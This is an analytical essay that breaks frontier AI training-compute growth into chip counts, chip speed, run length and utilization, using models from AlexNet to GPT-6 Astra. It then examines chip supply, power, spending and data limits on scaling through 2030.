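If one model's chip count is wrong by a factor of two, the shares of compute growth attributed to chips and to utilization each shift by 25 percentage points in the comparison between GPT-4 and Grok 3. They shift by 14 points between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, because total growth between those models is larger. Over six years of growth at 4.2x a year, the same error in the first or last model would shift each share by only 8 points.

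Sources on Grok 3 do disagree by this much. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the cluster size as 200,000 H100s, twice the number used above. That may be the cluster's size when xAI released the model rather than during pretraining. EPRI thinks the run may have taken around 120 days, not 90. The number format used for Grok 3 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate could easily be off by a factor of 1.5.

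Changing one input at a time gives these shares for the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3:

| Assumption | Number of chips | Chip performance | Duration | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 49% | 41% | −2% | 12% |
| Grok 3 used 200,000 chips | 74% | 41% | −2% | −13% |
| Grok 3 trained for 120 days | 49% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| Grok 3 trained in FP8 | 49% | 66% | −2% | −13% |
| GPT-4 used 1.5 times as much compute | 58% | 48% | −2% | −3% |

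An error in total compute affects every share because the total is the denominator of each one. The other changes affect only two shares each. The number of chips accounts for about half of the growth or more in every row, but chip performance accounts for more than that if Grok 3 trained in FP8. In that case, the calculated utilization also falls to 23% because it is measured against the FP8 peak.

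A 120-day run would bring Grok 3's implied utilization down to 34%, close to the values for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which is weak evidence for EPRI's longer estimate. With 200,000 chips in BF16, utilization would be only 23%, unusually low for pretraining on H100s. But a lower estimate of Grok 3's total compute would also reduce the implied utilization, so this doesn't settle how long the run lasted.

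Two older estimates for GPT-3 show how much assumptions about utilization matter. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022) used a speed of 28 trillion FLOP/s for each V100, slightly above the measured 24.6 trillion, which makes the run about 13 days long on 10,000 chips. In the comparison with Llama 3.1, this would raise duration's share of the growth in compute by less than 3 percentage points. *Carbontracker* assumed that the chips ran at their full peak of 130 trillion FLOP/s, so its estimate of chip time is less than a fifth of the figure from Patterson and colleagues. The run would then have lasted 2.8 days on the same number of chips. Duration's share would double to 70%, and utilization's would be −22%.

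Newer estimates still often rely on assumed utilization. When Epoch AI estimated training costs for two Chinese developers, it assumed 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The high end of that range is 2.3 times the low end, enough to shift the factors' shares of growth by 30 percentage points when total growth is as small as it was from GPT-4 to Grok 3.

### The growth in dollars

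We can also split the growth between models into spending and compute per dollar. Grok 4 is more useful than Grok 3 here, despite the problem with its total, because Epoch AI estimated both its cloud rental cost and its amortized cost, each at about $490 million.

GPT-4's amortized cost was $40 million, so spending rose about 12-fold while compute rose 24-fold. Compute per dollar improved 1.9-fold. In log terms, spending accounts for 79% of the growth and cheaper compute for 21%. If Grok 4 used only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spending's share would rise to 89%.

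Spending accounts for a larger share of the growth in compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4 than the 61% in the long-run trend because the estimated price of a chip-hour rose. GPT-4's run took about 57 million A100-hours at roughly $0.70 each, and Grok 4's took 246 million H100-hours at about $2.00 each. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak performance, but an hour on it costs 2.8 times as much in these estimates. Part of the price increase may come from differences in how the two studies calculated depreciation, so extrapolating from these two runs would be risky.

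### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 used much less compute than the largest runs of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the chip time into three phases and prices it at an assumed rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Phase | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
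|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.664 million | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2.788 million | $5.576 million |

Pretraining took 54 days. DeepSeek reported no irrecoverable jumps in the model's error and never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of one.

Llama 3.1 405B used 11.6 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, although Meta trained it on only 5% more tokens. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of parameters used for each token, which is 405 billion in Llama 3.1 and 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3. Meta supplied the extra compute by using eight times as many chips for 1.4 times as long. The chips had the same peak BF16 throughput, and implied utilization was 35% in both runs. On a log scale, the number of chips therefore accounts for 85% of the difference in compute, and duration accounts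 for the other 15%.

DeepSeek and Meta both averaged about 340 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip over their runs, even though DeepSeek used FP8, which doubles the peak. Communication limited the gain, because sending tokens to experts on other servers would have taken about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek had to schedule the two to overlap and reserved 20 processing units on each GPU for communication. It also kept attention and several other sensitive operations in 16 or 32 bits, where FP8's speedup doesn't apply.

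The H800's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products, so DeepSeek regularly moved partial sums to the general-purpose cores to be added in FP32. It also gave each small block of numbers its own scale factor. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, these methods kept the FP8 models' error within 0.25% of the BF16 models'.

By DeepSeek's own evaluation, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks. It used less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and came out 21 months after GPT-4. This is good evidence that a developer could get close to the frontier with a fairly small cluster. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that better algorithms could continue to improve models even if compute stopped growing.

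DeepSeek's small training run doesn't show that the largest runs stopped growing, since Grok 3 came out less than two months later and used roughly 100 times as much compute. A more efficient method can also make a large run more attractive, because the same cluster can then train a better model. DeepSeek's cluster wasn't small purely by choice. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, its chief executive said that bans on shipping advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

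The $5.6 million cost leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. DeepSeek also improved the model's reasoning by training it on outputs from its R1 series, which had its own development costs. The reported chip-hours, which some people have doubted, are at least plausible for a model of this size, since 35% utilization is ordinary for a large run.

Reflection pretrained Beam in 2026 with almost the same compute as DeepSeek, but in 22 days instead of 54. It used three times as many chips, each with 2.3 times the BF16 peak, for 6.8 times the total peak performance. The run was only 2.5 times as fast because implied utilization was 13%, compared with 35% for DeepSeek. Log shares are useless for this pair because total compute rose by less than 2%. Dividing by the logarithm of such a small increase would give the number of chips a share of about 6,500%.

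## How the shares have changed since the 1950s

Before about 2010, most of the growth in training compute came from better hardware. Between 2012 and 2016, compute grew mainly because researchers went from training on one or two chips to hundreds. Since 2018, the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs have contributed more evenly. Growth since 2024 is the hardest to break down, because company budgets have kept rising quickly while public estimates for the largest runs have barely moved since early 2025.

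### Before 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, or grew 1.48x a year. They compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, or grows 1.41x a year. With steady growth, a log share is just the ratio of the two doubling times:

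21.3 months ÷ 24 months = 89%

Compute rose about 7-billion-fold over those 58 years, and Moore's law alone would have raised it 540-million-fold. That leaves a factor of only about 12 for bigger machines, longer runs and larger budgets combined. At the recent pace of 5x a year, frontier compute grows 12-fold in about a year and a half.

The estimate is rough because it rests on 19 models, or one every three years. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 17.0 to 29.3 months, so hardware's share could be from 71% to more than 100%. Transistor density is also only a stand-in for the price of computing. But the energy efficiency of computers gives a similar answer. At the rates given earlier for Koomey's law, it grew about 1.5x a year on average between 1950 and 2010, almost exactly as fast as training compute.

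An addendum to OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, a rate that better chips alone would explain. AI funding went through booms and busts in those decades, but OpenAI found little trace of them in the compute data, which also suggests that budgets weren't driving the growth.

### From two chips to hundreds

Growth in training compute sped up around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, or grew 4.4x a year. GPU price-performance grew only about 1.33x a year, so cheaper hardware's share of compute growth fell to about a fifth.

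OpenAI looked at the most compute-intensive results instead and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or 11.5x a year. It attributed this mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Its worked examples have enough detail to check that claim:

| System | Year | Chips | Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
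| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| VGG | 2014 | 4 | 5.1 | 15 | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Deep Speech 2 | 2015 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Xception | 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 2.7 × 10²¹ |

From AlexNet to Xception, both image-recognition networks, training compute rose about 880-fold. The number of chips rose 30-fold, their speed 5.4-fold and the length of the run 5.5-fold. On a log scale, these account for 50%, 25% and 25% of the growth. Each of Xception's K80 cards has two GPUs, and counting GPUs instead of cards would raise the share of chip numbers to 60% and lower that of chip speed to 15%. With Neural Architecture Search as the end point, the shares are 70% for chip numbers, 11% for chip speed and 19% for run length. Xception is the better comparison, because the search trained 12,800 small networks, which are much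 easier to spread over many chips than one large model.

Utilization's share of the growth is zero here only because OpenAI assumed the same 33% utilization for all three systems. For AlexNet, counting the operations directly gives nearly the same total as the hardware method, so the assumption must be roughly right there.

The move to more chips depended on new methods as well as money. Until about 2016, according to OpenAI, larger runs had limited value because splitting batches among more chips brought diminishing returns. Very large batches, searches over many network designs, and game-playing systems that generate their own training games then let researchers make good use of hundreds of chips.

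The headline result, a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, is less certain. It implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's later figure is 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would make the increase only about 1,400-fold. But growth was fast even without AlphaGo Zero. Neural Architecture Search, only four years after AlexNet, used more than 5,000 times as much compute.

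### Unused computing power

Growth of 11.5x a year couldn't have lasted long. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If compute had kept growing at that rate while price-performance improved 1.33x a year, the cost of a cluster would have risen from $5 million to $1 trillion in less than six years. In July 2018, Carey asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast.

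Growth in frontier training compute slowed to 4.2x a year after 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that researchers had been drawing on a "compute overhang" of existing machines, and had used it up by the time training runs reached about 10²² FLOP.

Chip counts fit this account well. They rose 400-fold in the four years from AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search. Another four years at that pace would have required 320,000 chips in one run by late 2020, about 32 times as many as GPT-3 reportedly used. Companies also had much larger fleets they could redirect to training because, as OpenAI noted in 2018, most neural-network computing still went to serving users.

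Still, Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and growth may not have slowed in the way the explanation requires. Without the two AlphaGo outliers, a trend that changes slope in 2018 and a trend that jumps upward once fit the frontier data about equally well. Both fit better than a single straight line in every resample.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second interpretation. They argued that large companies broke away from the old trend in late 2015 with far bigger models, presumably because they had bigger budgets, and that growth then continued from the higher level. Among record-setting models, excluding the same two AlphaGo systems, compute doubled every 7.2 months before the break and every 7.5 months after it, so growth barely slowed. But these rates are based on only seven and nine models, respectively. Sevilla and colleagues also picked out the large models by eye before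 finding a statistical threshold that matched their choice, and their estimates of the jump range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold in different passages of the paper.

The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because companies can use up idle hardware only once, and in sparse data a short burst of very fast growth looks much like a jump. I think there is good evidence that spare computing power existed, but we can't say how much of the change in growth it explains.

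### The mix since 2018

The table compares the shares for different periods. The first row uses Moore's law in place of measured chip speed, and the last row leaves out a 12% share for utilization.

| Period | Evidence | Compute growth per year | Number of chips | Chip speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | trend of 19 models | 1.48x | – | 89% | – |
| 2012–2016 | AlexNet to Xception | 5.4x | 50% | 25% | 25% |
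| 2012–2016 | AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search | 8.6x | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| Since 2018 | trend of frontier models | 4.2x | 41% | 27% | 33% |
| 2023–2025 | GPT-4 to Grok 3 | 4.3x | 49% | 41% | −2% |

The number of chips grew 2.3x to 4.5x a year from AlexNet to the two systems of 2016, but has grown only 1.69x a year since 2018. Run length grew about 1.5x a year in the earlier period and 1.53x in the later one, while chip speed grew 1.3x to 1.5x and then 1.41x. Any slowdown in total growth was therefore mostly in the number of chips, and run length and chip speed gained share without growing any faster.

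The estimated growth in chip speed depends on where the later period starts. Epoch AI found growth of about 1.6x a year when it started the fit in 2017 and 1.41x when it started in 2018. If the data run to 2025, eight years at 1.6x make a 43-fold gain and seven years at 1.41x make an 11-fold gain, so the added year would have to contribute almost a factor of four. A fitted growth rate can't be split into yearly gains this way, but a gain of that size is plausible, since the V100's tensor cores alone made chips almost four times faster. That one-time gain could be counted in either the earlier period or the later one.

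In the economic breakdown, rising budgets account for most of the growth. Jaime Sevilla made the same point in Filan's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, and offered two guesses about why developers raised their budgets steadily instead of all at once. The first is that they want to learn from each run before risking more money on the next, since a failure at full scale is very expensive. The second is that they gain from waiting, because the same money will buy better chips and algorithms later.

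### Bigger budgets without bigger runs

Since 2024, a company's total compute has become a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Yet most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of 5x a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. The frontier trend continued in 2025 largely because of xAI, whose models were trained with more compute than their rivals but weren't better by a similar margin.

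GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a flagship model's training compute falling while its developer's budget grew. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later phases. GPT-5 could use less in total because new reinforcement learning methods had made the later phases far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

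OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have taken more time, experiments and specially designed training tasks, and competitors were already ahead in programming. OpenAI apparently chose to push post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total than GPT-4.5 did, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

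The link between a company's budget and one run has several steps:

money for the run = compute budget × share for research and development × the run's share of that

Suppose a company's budget quadruples, the research share falls from two-thirds to half, and the run's share of research halves. The run then gets 4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as much money. The real shares are small enough to move a lot. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. (Their share of the actual operations is probably higher, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.)

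The rest goes to running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users in 2025, a larger share than in 2024. Its internal use is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month.

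As with DeepSeek-V3 and Beam, log shares are not very useful for the latest record runs, because total compute barely changed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Grok 3, released five months earlier, it gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ in one list and 4.6 × 10²⁶ in another, so compute rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4. If xAI doubled the number of chips between Grok 3 and Grok 4, the chip count's share of the growth would be at least 190%. Total compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, so any factor that increased would get a negative share.

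The evidence for these recent comparisons is very weak. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed as above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, eight have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with low precision. But elsewhere Epoch AI gives ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days for what appears to be the same run. At 40% utilization, those ranges imply 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the upper end is almost nine times the listed figure. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is better supported than any compute figure for either model.

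Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, fast enough to rise from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. After that, further growth in post-training would substantially increase total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its largest run supports that prediction.

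It is less clear that Astra returned to the old trend. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 GB200s would need more than a year for that. Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs and may have used a shorter number format, which could bring the time down to several months. But without a published duration or compute total, we can't tell how far below the trend it was, if at all.

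## How much room each factor has left

Utilization can't exceed 100%, and runs can't get much longer before developers would do better to start later. Using all the likely room in both would add only about one year of growth at the recent rate of 4.2x per year. Nearly all growth beyond that has to come from more chips and faster ones, so it depends on how quickly the chip industry expands and who pays for it.

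### Utilization and run length

Dividing logarithms converts a remaining multiple into time:

years of growth = log of the multiple ÷ log 4.2

A doubling, for example, is worth 0.301 ÷ 0.623 = 0.48 years, or just under six months.

| | Today | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 40% | 40% (no gain) | 60% (1.5x) | 80% (2x) |
| Run length | 100 days | 4.6 months (1.4x) | 8.6 months (2.6x) | 21 months (6.4x) |
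| Both together | – | 1.4x | 3.9x | 12.8x |
| Time at 4.2x a year | – | 3 months | 11 months | 21 months |

A utilization of 60% would be slightly better than the best published training runs, and a single large matrix multiplication achieves 80% on an H100. The run lengths come from the model of the longest worthwhile run, assuming algorithms improve 10x, 3x and 1.3x a year. Even the low case could be too optimistic, because reinforcement learning may reduce average utilization below 40%.

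Spread over four years, the middle case would add 1.4x a year, about as much as faster chips have contributed. Then it would stop.

Moving from FP8 to FP4 would add at most another six months of growth. The table omits number formats because the physical breakdown already includes their gains under faster chips.

### If runs stop getting longer

The largest runs with known lengths have all taken about three months since 2023, so run length may already have stopped growing. If the number of chips per run keeps growing 1.69x a year and chip speed 1.41x, training compute will grow 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.4x a year. To keep compute growing 4.2x a year, a developer would have to multiply the number of chips in each run by 4.2 ÷ 1.41 = 3.0 every year.

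The table applies both rates to GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs, which are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s and drew an estimated 240 MW. It assumes that energy efficiency improves 1.4x a year.

| Developer's choice | Compute growth | GPUs in September 2030 | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add chips at the old rate | 2.4x | 820,000 | 8 million | 2 GW |
| Add enough chips to stay on trend | 4.2x | 7.9 million | 78 million | 19 GW |

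The 2.4x figure probably exaggerates the slowdown, because the separate trends for chips, speed and duration multiply to only 3.65x a year, less than the measured 4.17x. Dividing the measured growth by the growth in duration gives 4.17 ÷ 1.53 = 2.7x. For leading language models, whose compute grew faster and whose runs lengthened more slowly, the same calculation gives 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6x.

Compute also stayed on trend from GPT-4 to Grok 3 without a longer training run. But much of that growth came from a threefold increase in chip speed, which developers can't count on every two years.

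### The supply of new chips

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3x a year (90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x) starts in 2022, so it includes the surge that followed ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of Rubin by July. Google's supply has recently grown faster. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

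These rates are for quarterly sales. After sales growth slows, the installed total keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because recent sales are still large compared with everything sold before. The total tripled in 2025, and its growth should gradually fall toward 2.5x a year if sales keep to their current trend.

If the compute used for a training run grows 4.2x a year and the world's computing capacity grows 2.5x a year, the share of that capacity a run needs rises about 1.7x a year (4.2 ÷ 2.5).

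### How long the leading companies can outgrow the supply

AI companies can keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute for some time, because they started with a fairly small one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but only 12 to 16 million were probably running, depending on how long buyers take to install them, so the three companies had 20 to 30% of the running total. Much of the rest serves cloud customers, smaller AI developers and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds and advertising.

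If the three companies' combined capacity grows 4.2x a year, the time they have left is

years left = log (limit ÷ current share) ÷ log (4.2 ÷ world growth)

| World growth per year | Share at the end of 2025 | Half of world capacity | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 20% | autumn 2027 | early 2029 |
| 2.5x | 30% | end of 2026 | spring 2028 |
| 3x | 20% | autumn 2028 | autumn 2030 |
| 3x | 30% | mid-2027 | summer 2029 |

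The 2.5x rows fit the newer sales data better. They also leave less time than Epoch AI's illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and reach about 80% within five years, because their compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x.

No three companies could realistically get all of the world's AI computing capacity, because Google and Meta own about a third of the AI chips and have their own models to train. If Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are added to the three, Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 total 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51% of running capacity. The five together could therefore increase their share by a factor of at most about 2 to 2.6. Competition for chips is already affecting prices, with hourly GPU rental prices rising about 30% in early 2026.

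A single run has more room to grow than a company does. World capacity was probably around 30 million H100-equivalents when OpenAI released Astra, so Astra's training run used less than 1% of it. The run used about a seventh of OpenAI's own capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI gave half its chips to one run, that run could be 3.5 times as large, which is equal to about ten months of growth at 4.2x a year. But OpenAI would have far fewer chips for users and experiments, and it could make this gain only once.

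### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how large a training run the physical supplies available in 2030 would allow. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that a developer could obtain 10 to 40% of the available chips or power.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
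| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which is what growth of 4x a year would produce. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. It did not settle whether anyone would pay for such a run.

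So far, training compute is consistent with the projection of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Reaching the 2030 figure from Grok 4 would take growth of only 3.0x a year. Astra's total isn't public, but if it trained for 100 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, it used about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and reaching the 2030 figure from there would take growth of 3.5x a year.

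Chip supply has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Its forecast cited projections of 1.5 to 2 million H100 shipments in 2024, but its later data show sales of about 2.7 million H100s and H200s. In the same forecast, Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require the world to have produced close to 100 million H100-equivalents, assuming one developer could get a fifth of them. At 2.5x growth a year, cumulative sales would pass 100 million in autumn 2027.

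Power is also ahead of the forecast, in which campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW in 2026. The forecast also had AI data centers in the United States growing from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. The world had about 30 GW by the end of 2025. If half of that was in the US, as Epoch AI assumed in a later power study, the country reached about half of its 2030 forecast in two years.

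The forecast looks weakest in its assumption about run length. Epoch AI calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 GW, assuming it lasted three times as long as the Llama 3.1 405B run, which Epoch put at 72 days. Doing the same computation in 100 days would need about 13 GW. The largest single site planned for 2028 has 2.3 GW, so the developer would have to connect many sites.

### Memory and factories

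The 2024 forecast was that production of AI chips would grow 30 to 100% a year. Actual growth has been near the top of that range or above. If the computing power sold grows 2.5x a year and performance per chip grows 1.4x, the number of chips grows about 1.8x, or 80%, and faster if we count Blackwell's two dies separately.

Epoch AI identified two bottlenecks, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into a finished chip. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. One analyst firm expected production of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028, and SK Hynix, the leading supplier, expected demand to grow 60% a year. Both rates are well below 1.8x a year. Memory makers got much of their early increase by converting factories that made ordinary memory, and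 they can't do that indefinitely.

Ordinary chip factories weren't a bottleneck in 2024, because AI used little of their capacity. The 2 million H100s projected for that year would have taken about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that type of chip. The spare capacity is another one-time gain. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay that predicts much slower growth, estimates that AI uses 5 to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. Starting from 10%, growth of 1.8x a year would take AI to half of that capacity in less than three years and all of it in four. Another commenter expects factory capacity to become a problem around 2028, which fits this calculation.

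After that, chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. TSMC's total capacity grew 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, and Epoch AI estimated that it could grow 27% a year if investment rose 50% a year. With chips improving 1.4x a year, the computing power sold would grow 1.5x to 1.8x a year.

Shortages may affect serving users or training first, depending on what companies choose to protect. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them, and in November its *AI chips* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply. Better hardware for serving helps somewhat, because it lets a company serve more users without giving them a larger share of its chips. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6x.

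### A trillion dollars a year

Worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. In the US, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP by early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Even the present growth in supply will be hard to pay for. Price-performance improves about 1.35x a year, so sales can grow 2.5x a year only if spending grows 1.85x (2.5 ÷ 1.35). Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach $3.4 trillion in 2028 and $11.7 trillion in 2030, about a tenth of current world output. Keeping supply growth at 4x would require spending to almost triple every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

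Flat spending wouldn't stop growth at once, because companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they have. If spending stopped rising after a period of 2.5x growth and price-performance kept improving 1.35x a year, the installed total would grow as follows (ignoring old chips that owners retire):

| Year after spending levels off | Growth in installed computing power |
|---|---|
| First | 2.1x |
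| Second | 1.7x |
| Third | 1.6x |
| Fourth | 1.5x |

The growth rate would eventually settle at 1.35x. A developer could grow its training runs somewhat faster by giving them a larger share of its chips.

Lower chip prices could also increase computing power without more spending. Epoch AI notes that most spending goes to Nvidia, whose high margins make its chips worse value than some custom chips, such as Google's TPU v6e. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a data center with Nvidia GPUs would cost 30 to 60% less if those margins mostly disappeared. The same money would then buy 1.4 to 2.5 times as much computing power, equal to three to eight months of growth at 4.2x a year.

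### The case for a slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028* measures the largest training systems instead of runs. The largest had about 24,000 A100s in 2022 and 100,000 H100s in 2024, and the essay's forecast for 2026 was 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell GPUs at OpenAI's Abilene site. On these figures, computing power grows about 3.55x a year and cost about 2.35x. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which the essay describes as barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it describes as probably impossible without a huge commercial success. Once budgets stop rising, computing power can grow only through better price-performance, at 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years.

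Its prediction for Abilene was good. By November 2026, the site had reached 400,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about a million H100-equivalents. But Astra used only around a quarter of that number, so the largest run grew more slowly than the largest system.

The estimate of 1.4x a year may be too low for the years after spending levels off. One commenter estimates 1.3x a year from chip production and 1.2x from better hardware, which combine to 1.56x. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. The essay's author replies that more expensive manufacturing would offset some of the growth. Even the commenter's rate is far below 4x a year.

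The essay also argues that text for training will run out. If a model has *r* training tokens for each parameter, the six-operation rule gives

tokens = √(r × training compute ÷ 6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter, the best ratio in a well-known 2022 study. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens. But sparse models seem to need more text, and at 240 tokens per parameter, the run would need 1,400 trillion. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, train on images and video, or generate new data. They can also use the compute for reinforcement learning. The essay expressed doubt that reinforcement learning would work at a large scale, but developers have since invested heavily in it.

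### The case for continued growth

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has three scenarios for the cost of the largest training cluster in 2030. In the middle one, spending keeps growing about 3x a year, which sustains compute growth of 4.6x a year, until the cluster costs $200 billion. Spending growth then slows to 20% a year as power and chips run short. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. In the conservative one, AI progress is disappointing and the cost levels off at $30 billion.

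Companies have already come close to the conservative figure. At about $48,000 per GPU, the 440,000 Blackwells that Epoch AI originally estimated for Colossus 2 would cost $21 billion. But the hardware for Astra's run cost only about $5 billion. If that grew 3x a year, it would reach about $180 billion by early 2030, close to the middle scenario.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also projects that the trends will continue until then. It lists investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons they might change. Developers can also choose to pause training. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in August and September 2026 after safety incidents, according to Axios and the Associated Press.

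Optimists base their case mostly on revenue. Anthropic's borrowing suggests that financing isn't the immediate limit, and Epoch AI expects lenders to fund larger projects if revenue keeps rising. If spending grows 1.85x a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it will total roughly $24 trillion by the end of 2030. With the equipment's cost spread over five years of use, revenue would have to cover about $4.9 trillion a year, before electricity, staff or profit.

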